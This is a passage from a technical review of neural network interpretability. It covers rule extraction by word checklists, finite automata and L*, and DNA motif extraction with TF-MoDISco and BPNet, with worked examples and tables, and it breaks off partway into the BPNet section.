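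Checklists of 16 words agreed with the classifiers on an average of 88.8% of test inputs across six two-class tasks. Gao and colleagues also checked the 281 test inputs that the classifiers got wrong, which Murdoch and Szlam's figures do not settle. J-Miner's checklists repeated 66.2% of those errors, while checklists based on words present in the text repeated 50.9%, about what guessing would give. The comparison used single words, not phrases, so a good phrase list might have done better.

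Each word in J-Miner's checklist is a label for an internal state that the translation step associates with that word, so a word can be marked active without appearing in the input. In one sentiment example, the checklist recorded both "worse" and "amazing" as active although the input contained neither. It would therefore be a mistake to read the checklist as a list of words that the classifier looks for, even where it predicts the classifier's decisions correctly.

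## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

Phrase lists are a weak rule language. No finite list of phrases can tell whether a long string contains an even number of a's, because two strings can contain the same short phrases and still differ by one a. A finite automaton can do this easily. It has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and letter. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last letter. For strings of a's and b's, two states are enough to check for an even number of a's:

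| Current state | Next state after a | Next state after b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Odd | Even | Yes |
| Odd | Even | Odd | No |

The string abba takes the automaton from Even to Odd, keeps it there for two letters and returns it to Even, so the automaton accepts it. In this field, a language is any set of strings, and a regular language is one that some finite automaton recognises.

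A recurrent network that classifies strings works in a similar way, with its memory vector as the state. But the vector is made of real numbers, so it has far too many possible values to list. Extraction means finding an automaton with few states that classifies strings the same way the network does.

### Grouping hidden states into cells

The usual method in the 1990s was to group similar memory vectors. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the range of each memory unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives q^N cells, each of which is a possible state of the automaton. A program starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each letter and records which cell the network moves to. The first vector to enter a cell represents the whole cell from then on. When the program stops finding new cells, a standard algorithm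 merges equivalent states.

The extracted automaton depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from one trained network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training strings.

This choice works well for recovering the original rule. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. On random strings of 1,000 letters, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average and the chosen automata only 0.02%. The automata must therefore have disagreed with the networks on about 4.6% of these strings, which means they matched the original rule more closely than they matched the networks.

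Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objects to all of these methods. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input, and two nearby vectors may eventually give different outputs. Kolen started a three-unit network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and after fifty they had spread across its full range of states. Dividing the state space into smaller cells would only delay this spread.

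Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of cells can determine what kind of machine the system appears to be. In one example, an observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. This gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Over many possible speeds, these strings form a language that no finite automaton recognises. An observer who divides the same circle into three regions gets a language from a still more complex class.

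The three automata from one network suggest that Kolen was right to worry about automata read directly from a partition. His objection is weaker against claims about which strings a network accepts. Neither of his examples takes any input, and the observer of the wheel chooses the output as well as the cells. A trained classifier has a fixed alphabet and a fixed accept-or-reject output, so the set of strings it accepts doesn't depend on the partition.

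That set is enough to define the states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) sets out, two strings lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when no continuation makes one acceptable and the other not.

### L* on the two-state example

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds these states by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a complete automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

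L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a string read so far, each column is a continuation, and each entry shows whether the teacher accepts the two joined. L* treats rows with identical entries as the same state.

Suppose the teacher is a network that accepts strings with an even number of a's. L* begins with the empty string, which the network accepts, and then tries each letter. The network accepts b, so b matches the empty string and needs no new state. It rejects a, so a becomes a second state. L* then extends a by one letter. The network accepts aa, which matches the empty string, and rejects ab, which matches a. Every extension now leads to a known state, so the table gives the two-state automaton above after five membership queries. The teacher confirms it and L* stops.

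Now suppose the network was trained only on strings with at most two a's, and learned to reject strings with exactly one a and accept everything else. It classifies all its training strings correctly and gives the same answers to the same five queries, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time a correct teacher returns a counterexample such as aaa, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects. From it, L* derives a new continuation, the single letter a, and adds a column:

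| String so far | Followed by nothing | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | accept | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | accept |
| aab | accept | accept |

The empty string and aa used to match but now differ, so aa becomes a third state. Both extensions of aa match it, which closes the table. The new automaton distinguishes strings with no a's, one a, and two or more a's. It reproduces the network's behavior exactly, including the network's failure to recognize even numbers of a's correctly.

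If the language is regular, L* always ends with the smallest correct automaton, and *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm. But the guarantee requires a teacher that answers equivalence queries correctly, which is hard to arrange for a neural network.

### A neural network as the teacher

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L* on a trained recurrent network, which as far as they knew had not been done before. Membership queries only require running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues compared the proposed automaton with a partition of the network's state space, and refined the partition only when the comparison showed it was too coarse.

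In its simplest form, the comparison starts with every memory vector in one cell. A program runs the network and the proposed automaton in parallel. For the two-state automaton, it first pairs the cell with Even. After the letter a, the network is still in the only cell but the automaton is in Odd, so one cell corresponds to two states. Either the automaton has too many states or the partition has too few cells.

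To settle this, the program looks for a continuation that separates the two automaton states. Here the empty continuation is enough, since Even accepts and Odd rejects. The program then runs the two full strings, the empty string and the string a, through the network. If the network and the automaton classified either string differently, that string would be a counterexample for L*. Here their classifications match on both strings, so the error is in the partition. The program splits the cell using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of vectors with a wide margin, and restarts the comparison.

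Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine because the program has checked it on the network. The program's acceptance of an automaton is less reliable. For example, with the network that rejects only strings with one a, the program continues to aaa and finds the error if the vector for aa falls in a new cell. If that vector falls in the same cell as the starting vector, the program stops exploring and accepts the wrong automaton. Kolen's objection therefore still partly applies, because the partition can no longer create a false counterexample but still affects where the program looks for errors.

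Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that an automaton can agree with the partition without agreeing with the network. They reduce this risk by making the first split much finer, along ten dimensions at once, and by also checking some known or random strings. Without these precautions, the method accepted most first proposals immediately, and the resulting automata agreed with their networks on only 54 to 75% of test strings (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*).

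### Automaton sizes and fidelity

The standard benchmark is a set of seven small languages called the Tomita grammars. One contains all strings of 0s and 1s without three consecutive 0s. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each language and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under a second. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also obtained faithful automata for all seven, using a method that combines states instead of splitting cells. The test is easy because none of these languages needs an automaton with more than five states.

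For a harder test, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random automata and trained six networks on each. Half the networks were LSTMs and half were GRUs, a related type of recurrent network with gates. They gave L* 30 seconds per network and compared it with two methods that fix the cells in advance: Omlin and Giles's division into intervals, with 500 seconds per network, and k-means, which groups vectors into a chosen number of clusters. The table shows averages for the ten-state targets.

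| Network and size | Network's test accuracy (%) | States from L* | L* fidelity (%) | k-means fidelity (%) | States from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91 | 67.8 | 88 | 67 | 77,538 |
| LSTM, 500 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 89 | 64,720 |
| GRU, 50 | 94 | 76.2 | 92 | 83 | 100,417 |
| GRU, 500 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 98 | 82,378 |

Fidelity here is how often an extracted automaton agrees with the network on random strings of 1,000 letters. Murdoch and Szlam did not report this kind of direct agreement for their phrase lists. The interval method ran out of time and left transitions undefined, so its automata for the two larger networks could not process any of the strings to the end.

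Large networks can be easier to summarise than small ones. The networks of size 500 learned their targets perfectly, and L* extracted a ten-state automaton from each. The smaller networks made mistakes, and their automata had about seven times as many states and were slightly less faithful. On harder targets, where networks reached only 74 to 79% test accuracy, 1,000 seconds of extraction produced automata with 728 to 830 states on average and a fidelity of 81 to 90% on the longest strings. Automata of that size may be fairly faithful, but hardly anyone could read them.

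### Counterexamples in networks with perfect test scores

The search for counterexamples also tests the network. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters allowed between them. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within ten seconds, L* produced a candidate automaton that described the intended language exactly.

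The small automaton matched both the task and the test results. After searching for another 85 seconds, the program found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the automaton described the task correctly but not the network. After 400 seconds, L* had a 118-state automaton that agreed with the network on all its training strings and at least 99.9% of sampled strings at every length tested.

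Another LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses also had perfect training and test scores. The program soon found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, a random search found no errors other than the example supplied at the start. However, the extraction failed to produce a useful summary, because L* ran out of time after proposing a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

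A test set rarely includes strings like "25.net" because the people who build it have to think of such errors or come across them by chance. The L* program searches for strings on which a simple description fails. This search is a much stricter test of faithfulness than agreement on random strings, but finding no such string doesn't prove that the description is faithful.

### Nested brackets

Some languages, such as balanced brackets, have no finite automaton. After n opening brackets, only n closing brackets complete the string, so every depth needs its own state. An automaton that handles nesting up to depth d needs d + 1 states to count open brackets and one more for errors.

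Recurrent networks can learn some such languages. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén report that these networks can generalise in ways no finite automaton can. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a network on a real computer still has finitely many states, because its numbers have limited precision. But there are far too many of them for a readable description.

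Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and brackets nested up to 11 deep. L* produced a series of automata, each generally handling one more level of nesting than the last. After 400 seconds, it had reached depth 8 for both networks, and the final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of training strings. When random sampling replaced the partition, L* reached only depths 2 and 3, because random strings are rarely well nested.

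The 99.98% figure is misleading if we want to know what rule the network follows. The LSTM's automaton stops at depth 8, so it wrongly rejects every deeper string that the network correctly accepts. Such strings must be rare in the training data. The series of automata is more informative than any one of them, because a person can see that each adds a level of nesting. Weiss and colleagues describe later work by Yellin and Weiss that automates this step by inferring a grammar with unlimited nesting from the series.

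The series can also show where a network stops following the rule. Near the end of the GRU extraction, the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, and the next automaton no longer matched brackets to any fixed depth. Something similar happened with a GRU trained to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket. Weiss and colleagues treated this network as a classifier by counting a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol, including the end of the string, a probability of at least 1%. The 24th automaton had 26 states and accepted many correct nestings up to depth 3. The next automaton had 47 states, because the network accepts incorrect strings such as "[([a]])".

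### Sensor data, controllers and transformers

L* needs a finite alphabet, so it can't be applied directly to continuous measurements. *MEME* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020), which is unrelated to the DNA motif tool of the same name, returns to clustering for such data. It clusters a network's hidden states with k-means, names each cluster after its most common class label, and fits a decision tree to predict the next cluster from the current one and the new measurements. For a network that predicts whether a room is occupied, two clusters gave a fidelity of 95.9%. For one that predicts deaths in hospital, three clusters gave 87.5%, but only on patients for whom the network was relatively confident.

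Kolen's objection fully applies here. Kazhdan and colleagues chose the largest number of clusters that still had distinct names, such as "sick", "healthy" and "uncertain". They suggest that finer clusters might correspond to different types of illness. The hospital network therefore appears to have three states partly because each cluster needed a distinct name.

Recent work also extracts automata from recurrent networks that choose actions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that automata learning typically works poorly when there are many possible actions and observations. It instead trains a second network, with a fixed number of discrete memory states, to imitate the original network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* groups similar hidden states and proves properties of the resulting controller. Those proofs apply to the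 neural network only under additional conditions.

Extracting automata from transformers is harder because they don't update a single memory vector as they read. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) combines L* with an abstraction of the internal representations of encoder-only transformers, which read a whole string at once. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extracts automata that give an output at every state. It finds that a transformer can score perfectly on the usual accuracy measure and still have learned the wrong language, much like the email network. Transformers trained only on valid strings also failed to learn "garbage states", which an automaton enters after an error and never leaves.

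For text generators, *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes an approach that treats the transformer as a black box, approximates its changes of state with a continuous machine, and converts that machine into a finite automaton. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the type behind most large language models, to weighted automata, which assign a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. The reduction depends exponentially on one of its parameters, and the paper presents this as a reason why nobody has verified practical language models with automata. The reduction does not produce a readable automaton of a large language model.

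## TF-MoDISco: building DNA motifs from attribution scores

Automata suit recurrent networks, but networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA are often convolutional, and their natural summary is a list of motifs. TF-MoDISco (Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores) makes such a list by collecting the stretches of DNA with high attribution scores, grouping similar ones and averaging each group. Researchers had earlier tried to read motifs directly from the network's filters, but this works only for some networks.

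### Motifs from single filters

A first-layer filter looks much like a PWM, so one way to look for motifs is to treat each filter as a candidate. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019) runs the filter along every test sequence, finds its strongest response in each one, and keeps the sequences where that response is at least 70% of the filter's maximum possible response. It then cuts out the letters under the filter at those positions, aligns the pieces and counts the letters at each position.

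This fails when a motif is split across several filters. Koo and Eddy give the example of two filters that have learned GTG and CAC. The second layer can combine the positions of their matches to recognise CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC followed three letters later by GTG. The network has then learned three patterns, but its filters show only two fragments, both of which appear in all three.

Whether filters learn fragments depends largely on pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each block of neighbouring positions. Later layers can join fragments together if the blocks are small, but large blocks discard too much information about position, so the network can then predict well only if its first layer learns whole motifs. Koo and Eddy tested this using networks with 30 first-layer filters and artificial sequences with inserted known motifs for 12 proteins. Accuracy here is the area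 under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Pooling block | AUC | Filters matching an inserted motif | Filters matching any motif in the JASPAR database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.966 | 0.7% | 24.0% |
| 4 positions | 0.955 | 12.7% | 45.3% |
| 25 positions | 0.973 | 98.0% | 98.7% |

The first and last networks are about equally accurate, but the first network's filters would suggest that it had learned almost nothing. The 24% of its filters that match a database motif are also misleading, because nearly all of them match motifs that were never in the data. In a network with no pooling after the first layer, 84.7% of the second-layer filters matched an inserted motif, so that network had learned whole motifs in its second layer.

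Designers can force a network to have readable filters, but this can slightly reduce its performance. On real DNA, a network that pooled its first layer in blocks of 25 had an AUC of 0.903, against 0.918 for one without first-layer pooling, although raising the number of filters from 30 to 120 closed the gap. Even readable filters aren't labeled by importance. Koo and Eddy found that several filters often learned slightly different versions of one motif, and that the number of filters for a motif didn't reliably indicate its importance.

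### The highest-scoring window

Attribution scores largely avoid the problem of shared motifs because they trace the output back through every layer, which combines the effects of all the filters. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) used them in a very simple way. It computed the absolute value of gradient times input at each position, then picked the nine-letter window with the highest sum in each sequence.

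They did this for 500 bound sequences per protein and checked each window against the protein's known motif in JASPAR. For a convolutional network, an average of 243.9 of the 500 windows matched across 57 proteins. When they instead took the window under the most strongly responding filter, the average was 173.4.

A second network, which combined convolution with an LSTM, predicted binding better (an AUC of 0.925, against 0.902) but had only 168.1 matching windows. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest it also uses relationships between motifs. If so, the match rate partly measures how much a network relies on single known motifs, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the method's results misrepresent the network.

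*Position* (2026), which criticises the habit of evaluating genomic explanations by a few good examples, applies a similar test to five attribution methods on a network called NTv3. It takes the highest-scoring window of the known motif's length and measures its overlap with an annotated binding site. Median overlap was above 0.5 for the protein CTCF, but only 0.2 to 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, with many sequences near zero. As with other comparisons against laboratory data, low overlap could be due to the network or to the scores.

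Even with perfect scores, one window per sequence would be a poor summary, because it misses a second binding site and its fixed length cuts off longer motifs. It also leaves the reader with 500 separate strings. Most of the remaining work is finding which strings are copies of the same motif, and TF-MoDISco automates that step.

### Scores for letters that are absent

*Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes the full algorithm, which requires a set of one-hot encoded sequences and an attribution score for every letter in them. Shrikumar and colleagues report better results when users also supply hypothetical scores, which estimate the score each absent letter would get if it replaced the letter present.

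For gradient times input, the hypothetical score of an absent letter is simply the gradient at that letter. DeepLIFT gives each input a multiplier, which is its contribution divided by its difference from the reference. The hypothetical score reuses the current multiplier:

hypothetical score = new letter's difference from the reference × current multiplier

If the toy network that responds to GATA receives CGCTAG, which has a C in place of the first A in GATA, the total h is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. This is exactly at the ceiling, so DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference passes on every point at full value. The C scores 0, but an A in its place would earn 2 points, so the A's hypothetical score is 2. The hypothetical scores therefore spell out GATA even though the sequence contains GCTA. Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to autocomplete.

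The estimate is approximate because a real substitution would also change the multipliers. With an A in that position, the sequence would be CGATAG and the A would score 1.5. The output would stay at 6, so a high hypothetical score does not mean that the substitution would raise the prediction.

### From scores to seqlets

TF-MoDISco next looks for seqlets, the short stretches that it later groups into motifs. It adds up the actual scores in a window, then moves the window one letter and repeats until it reaches the end of the sequence. The software package tangermeme, which Schreiber describes in the paper of that name, includes a version of this step. Its default window is 21 letters, according to the package's *seqlet* page.

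To decide which totals are high, the algorithm needs a null distribution, meaning the totals to expect from noise. Users can get one by scoring shuffled sequences that keep the original frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs. Otherwise, TF-MoDISco fits a Laplace curve, which falls off exponentially on each side of a central peak. It first subtracts the most common total, so that the peak is at zero. For positive totals, the curve then gives

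P(total > s) = e^(−λs)

where a larger λ means a faster fall. Suppose half of the positive totals are below 0.1. Then λ must be ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9. If 90% are below 0.5, the same calculation at that point gives ln 10 / 0.5, or about 4.6. TF-MoDISco makes this estimate at every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th and keeps the largest λ. The reasoning is that low totals are mostly noise, while real motifs stretch the upper end and make the curve look flatter than noise would. With λ = 6.9, noise alone would put about 3% of positive totals above 0.5, compared with the 10% observed. Negative totals get their own curve.

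The program then mixes the null windows and actual windows, giving each group equal weight, and estimates what share of the windows at each total score comes from the null. It sets the threshold at the smallest total score where this share falls to a chosen false discovery rate, which is 20% by default in tangermeme.

However, if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of windows pass this threshold, the program moves it until the share is within these limits. As a result, the algorithm finds seqlets even when the scores are pure noise, and the actual false discovery rate may differ from the stated one.

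Finally, the program takes the highest-scoring window in a sequence and adds a flank on each side to make a seqlet. In tangermeme, the default flank is 10 letters, which makes the seqlet 41 letters long. The program then removes all windows that would overlap this seqlet by more than half, takes the highest-scoring one that remains, and repeats until no windows are left. Windows with strongly negative totals also become seqlets, since a pattern can lower the model's output.

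### Comparing seqlets

A network may predict the binding of several proteins at once, so TF-MoDISco first sorts seqlets into metaclusters by their effect on each output. Each metacluster has one value per output: 1 if its seqlets raise the output, −1 if they lower it, and 0 if there is no constraint. Two outputs allow 3² = 9 combinations. The program drops combinations with too few seqlets and assigns each seqlet to the most specific remaining one that fits. A pattern that raises the predicted binding of both proteins is therefore separated from one that raises the first and lowers the second, even if their sequences are similar.

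Within each metacluster, the program measures how similar the seqlets are. With 50,000 seqlets there are 1.25 billion pairs, too many to compare carefully, so it first compares them roughly using gapped k-mers. These are short strings with some positions left open, such as "G, A, anything, A". Each match in a seqlet gets the sum of the hypothetical scores at its fixed letters. These sums form a long list for each seqlet, and the program compares the lists by the angle between them. It then makes a finer comparison only between each seqlet and its 500 nearest neighbours, at most 25 million comparisons.

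For the finer comparison, Shrikumar and colleagues first tried correlation at the best alignment. They explain why they abandoned it with three invented rows of scores. The first row is the seqlet to match, and the other two are candidates:

| | Scores | Positions equal to the seqlet's | Correlation | Continuous Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seqlet | −1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1 | | | |
| Candidate A | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 7 | 0.98 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
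| Candidate B | −1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1 | 6 of 7 | 0.87 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

Correlation gives the higher score to candidate A, which agrees with the seqlet at only one position, because it multiplies paired scores. The 4 paired with another 4 contributes 16, while a −1 paired with a −1 contributes 1. Correlation also subtracts each row's mean first, and a single extreme score can shift that mean.

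Continuous Jaccard similarity replaces the products with overlaps. For two scores x and y, it defines

x ∩ y = min(|x|, |y|) × sign(x) × sign(y)

x ∪ y = max(|x|, |y|)

and divides the sum of the first over all positions by the sum of the second. For candidate A, the scores overlap only at the 4, and the larger values add up to 11, which gives 4/11. For candidate B, six positions overlap for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, again out of 11. The measure is 1 for identical rows and −1 for exact opposites.

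If the 4 marks the one letter that a protein cannot bind without, candidate A has the essential part and may be a better match than candidate B. The case for Jaccard similarity depends on single seqlets being noisy, so that one large score may be an accident. Shrikumar and colleagues seem to accept this, since they return to correlation later, when they compare motifs averaged over many seqlets.

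The program compares tables of actual and hypothetical scores. It divides each table by the sum of its absolute values, so that strong and weak copies of a motif can still match. It tries all alignments that overlap by at least 70%, and also flips one seqlet to its reverse complement, the same stretch of DNA read from the opposite strand (GATA becomes TATC). It takes the best result as the similarity. Seqlets whose neighbours rank very differently in the rough and fine comparisons tend to look like noise, and the program discards them.

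### Clustering, merging and trimming

Before clustering, TF-MoDISco adjusts the similarities for local density. Copies of a weak motif may resemble each other only loosely, so a similarity cutoff strict enough for a strong motif would fail to group them together. The program therefore measures closeness relative to each seqlet's ten or so nearest neighbours.

It then links similar seqlets into a network and searches for communities, which are groups with denser links inside than outside, so users don't have to choose the number of motifs in advance. The Louvain algorithm, the original choice for this step, can give different groups on different runs, so the program runs it 200 times, records how often each pair of seqlets ends up together, and clusters again using those frequencies. The program can instead use the newer Leiden algorithm, running it from 50 random starts and keeping the best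 result.

To turn a cluster into a motif, the program starts with the seqlet that has the largest scores and adds the others one by one, each at the position where it best matches the running average. It trims the ends where few seqlets are centred and narrows the motif to the 30 letters with the largest scores, plus some flanking letters. Each seqlet now has better boundaries, so the program re-cuts them all and repeats the clustering.

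Three corrections follow:

- The program tries to split each larger cluster in two, and accepts the split if the two averages have a correlation below 0.8.
- It merges motifs that are nearly the same, but only if every pair in the merged group is similar enough. Without this condition, a chain of small differences could join two quite different motifs.
- It dissolves clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets and moves their members to the closest remaining motif, if any is close enough.

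Shrikumar and colleagues chose the merging thresholds from experience. These thresholds determine whether two variants of a motif become one entry or two, so the number of motifs on the final list is not a count of the patterns the network distinguishes.

### The contribution weight matrix

The main output for each cluster is a contribution weight matrix (CWM), which gives the average contribution score of each letter at each position across the aligned seqlets. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced the CWM in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. TF-MoDISco also reports a position frequency matrix (PFM), which gives the share of seqlets that have each letter at each position. A PWM is calculated from these probabilities.

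Three invented seqlets, already aligned, are enough to build both:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seqlet 1 | C, 0.0 | G, 1.2 | A, 0.9 | T, 0.6 | A, 0.3 |
| Seqlet 2 | C, 0.1 | G, 1.0 | A, 0.8 | T, 0.5 | A, 0.5 |
| Seqlet 3 | C, −0.1 | G, 1.1 | A, 0.7 | T, 0.7 | T, 0.1 |

A letter absent from a seqlet counts as 0 there. For example, A at position 5 averages (0.3 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.27. Entries not shown below are zero.

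| Position | Letter | Frequency (PFM) | Average score (CWM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | G | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 3 | A | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | T | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | A | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 5 | T | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The two matrices differ at position 1. Every seqlet has a C there, so it looks as important as the G in the PFM, but the CWM shows that it contributed nothing on average. Such a C might be there because all three seqlets come from copies of the same repeated stretch of the genome. Avsec and colleagues found this on a large scale in real binding data.

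A CWM entry equals the letter's frequency multiplied by its average score when present. The entry for A at position 5 is 0.67 × 0.4. The entry for T is 0.03, both because T is rare and because it scores only 0.1 where it occurs. A common letter with a small effect can have the same entry as a rare letter with a large one, so it helps to read the CWM together with the PFM.

Like a PWM, a CWM doesn't show which letters occurred together, unless the clustering has separated the different combinations. It can also be no more faithful than the attribution scores it is built from. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the algorithm but don't measure how well its motifs predict the network's output, which would require a further rule for combining the CWM matches.

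### Settings and the faster rewrite

The TF-MoDISco repository now directs general users to tfmodisco-lite, a rewrite that is faster and uses less memory. On one dataset with 100,000 seqlets, the original took 5 hours and 35 GB of memory, while version 2.0.0 of the rewrite took a little over 1.5 hours and 8 GB. The rewrite uses Leiden clustering and has only two metaclusters, one for positive seqlets and one for negative. According to its documentation, versions from 2.0.0 on may give slightly different results from the original because of bug fixes and a different sorting algorithm.

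By default, tfmodisco-lite uses only the middle 400 letters of each sequence, as the original did to save time. For a network with a 2,114-letter input, this leaves out about four fifths of the input, so a motif that mattered only near the edges would be missing from the list.

The cap on the number of seqlets can cause a run to miss rare motifs. The paper on *ChromBPNet*, a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, reports runs with 50,000 seqlets for quality checks and 1,000,000 for detailed analysis. Suppose a motif accounts for one seqlet in 2,000 and the cap keeps a representative sample. The smaller run would then contain about 25 copies, fewer than the 30 that the technical note requires for a cluster, while the larger run would contain about 500.

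Researchers also change the window. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of protein binding in plants, used windows of 15 letters with flanks of 5 on each side, which makes seqlets of 25 letters. It set the false discovery rate to 15% and the minimum cluster size to 60. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, masking the protein-coding regions of the input produced long runs of zero scores, so the researchers could not run TF-MoDISco on whole sequences and instead analysed them in pieces of 100 letters.

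More choices may follow after the algorithm finishes. *CREsted*, a software package for modelling DNA that is active in particular cell types, runs tfmodisco-lite separately for each cell type and then merges similar motifs across runs. The most sharply defined motif in each group represents the whole group, so the published motif may be sharper than most of the patterns it represents.

### A comparison of seqlet callers

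The seqlet step has attracted the most attempts at improvement. Schreiber's tangermeme includes an alternative, the recursive seqlet caller, which produces seqlets of varying length. It sorts all attribution scores into bins and uses their frequencies to calculate how likely each total would be for a stretch of a given length, if the scores at different positions were independent. Writing f(v) for the share of positions with score v, the probability of a total s over t positions is

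Pₜ(s) = Σᵥ Pₜ₋₁(s − v) × f(v)

The program uses these probabilities to give every possible stretch a p-value, the chance of a total at least as high. It calls a stretch a seqlet if its p-value is below a threshold and so is the p-value of every shorter stretch inside it that has at least four letters. The second condition keeps a seqlet from including a long run of unimportant letters just because one letter in it has a very high score.

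Schreiber compared the recursive caller with TF-MoDISco's on 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters, each with CACGTG, the motif of the protein MYC, inserted at its centre. The attribution scores came from a BPNet network trained on MYC binding. Both callers found more than the expected one seqlet per sequence, and TF-MoDISco's seqlets covered much more of the DNA, even when the recursive caller's threshold was very permissive.

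Schreiber then scored both callers letter by letter, counting only the six inserted letters as correct. Varying the recursive caller's threshold gave a curve of precision (the share of called letters that are correct) against recall (the share of correct letters that are called). TF-MoDISco's result was close to this curve, so on this test the two callers appear to differ mainly in how many letters they call. The recursive caller was faster except on very small numbers of sequences.

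The test penalizes long seqlets. With 41 letters per seqlet, TF-MoDISco could not get a precision above 6/41, or about 15%, even if it called one perfectly placed seqlet in every sequence. Random DNA also contains CACGTG by chance. Any six letters have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching, so the 100 sequences should contain about 50 extra copies. Finding these copies lowers a caller's precision even though they are real matches, so extra seqlets aren't necessarily errors. Schreiber acknowledges the problem of chance matches and points out that it affects all callers.

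A smaller example from tangermeme's *Tutorial A4* shows where the additional calls come from. It uses one random sequence with three inserted motifs and attribution scores from the network Beluga. The recursive caller returned five seqlets and TF-MoDISco's caller returned 19, and both sets included the three motifs. TF-MoDISco's top three seqlets had totals of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.62, while the fourth had only 0.15. Most of the other 16 were called because the algorithm requires a minimum share of windows to pass. Shortening the window from 21 letters to 11 produced more weak seqlets, because each call then blocks out less of its surroundings.

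Calling too many seqlets does limited harm in TF-MoDISco, because the later steps can discard noise and trim flanks. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the seqlets directly, for example to count the binding sites a network responds to. tangermeme's *Seqlet Calling and Downstream Analyses* describes seqlet calling as "a somewhat subjective task". A newer package, tfmindi, offers several callers, including one that uses two thresholds and one that first smooths the scores with wavelets. Schreiber's comparison covers the seqlets but not the motifs built from them, so it is unclear how much a different caller would change the final list of motifs.

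## BPNet and ChromBPNet: what the extracted motifs revealed and left out

Avsec and colleagues developed the CWM while studying Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four proteins that help keep mouse embryonic stem cells unspecialised. They measured where each protein binds the genome and trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict those measurements from DNA sequence. They then used TF-MoDISco to extract motifs from the network and tested some of their conclusions by editing the DNA of living cells.

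### Predicting a binding profile

The measurements came from ChIP-nexus, in which an enzyme digests each DNA fragment from its ends until it reaches the bound protein. Sequencing shows where the enzyme stopped, which locates the protein almost to the base. Avsec and colleagues found 147,974 1,000-base regions with a reproducible signal for at least one of the four proteins.

BPNet scans a region with 64 filters, each 25 bases wide, then applies nine layers that combine increasingly distant positions. For each protein and each DNA strand, it predicts the total number of sequencing reads and how they are spread over the region's 1,000 positions. On chromosomes left out of training, it predicted the positions of strong signal about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted total reads less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between prediction and measurement, compared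 with 0.94 between repeats.

To reduce the 2,000 values of a two-strand profile to one number for DeepLIFT, Avsec and colleagues used a weighted sum:

score of a base = Σ p × c

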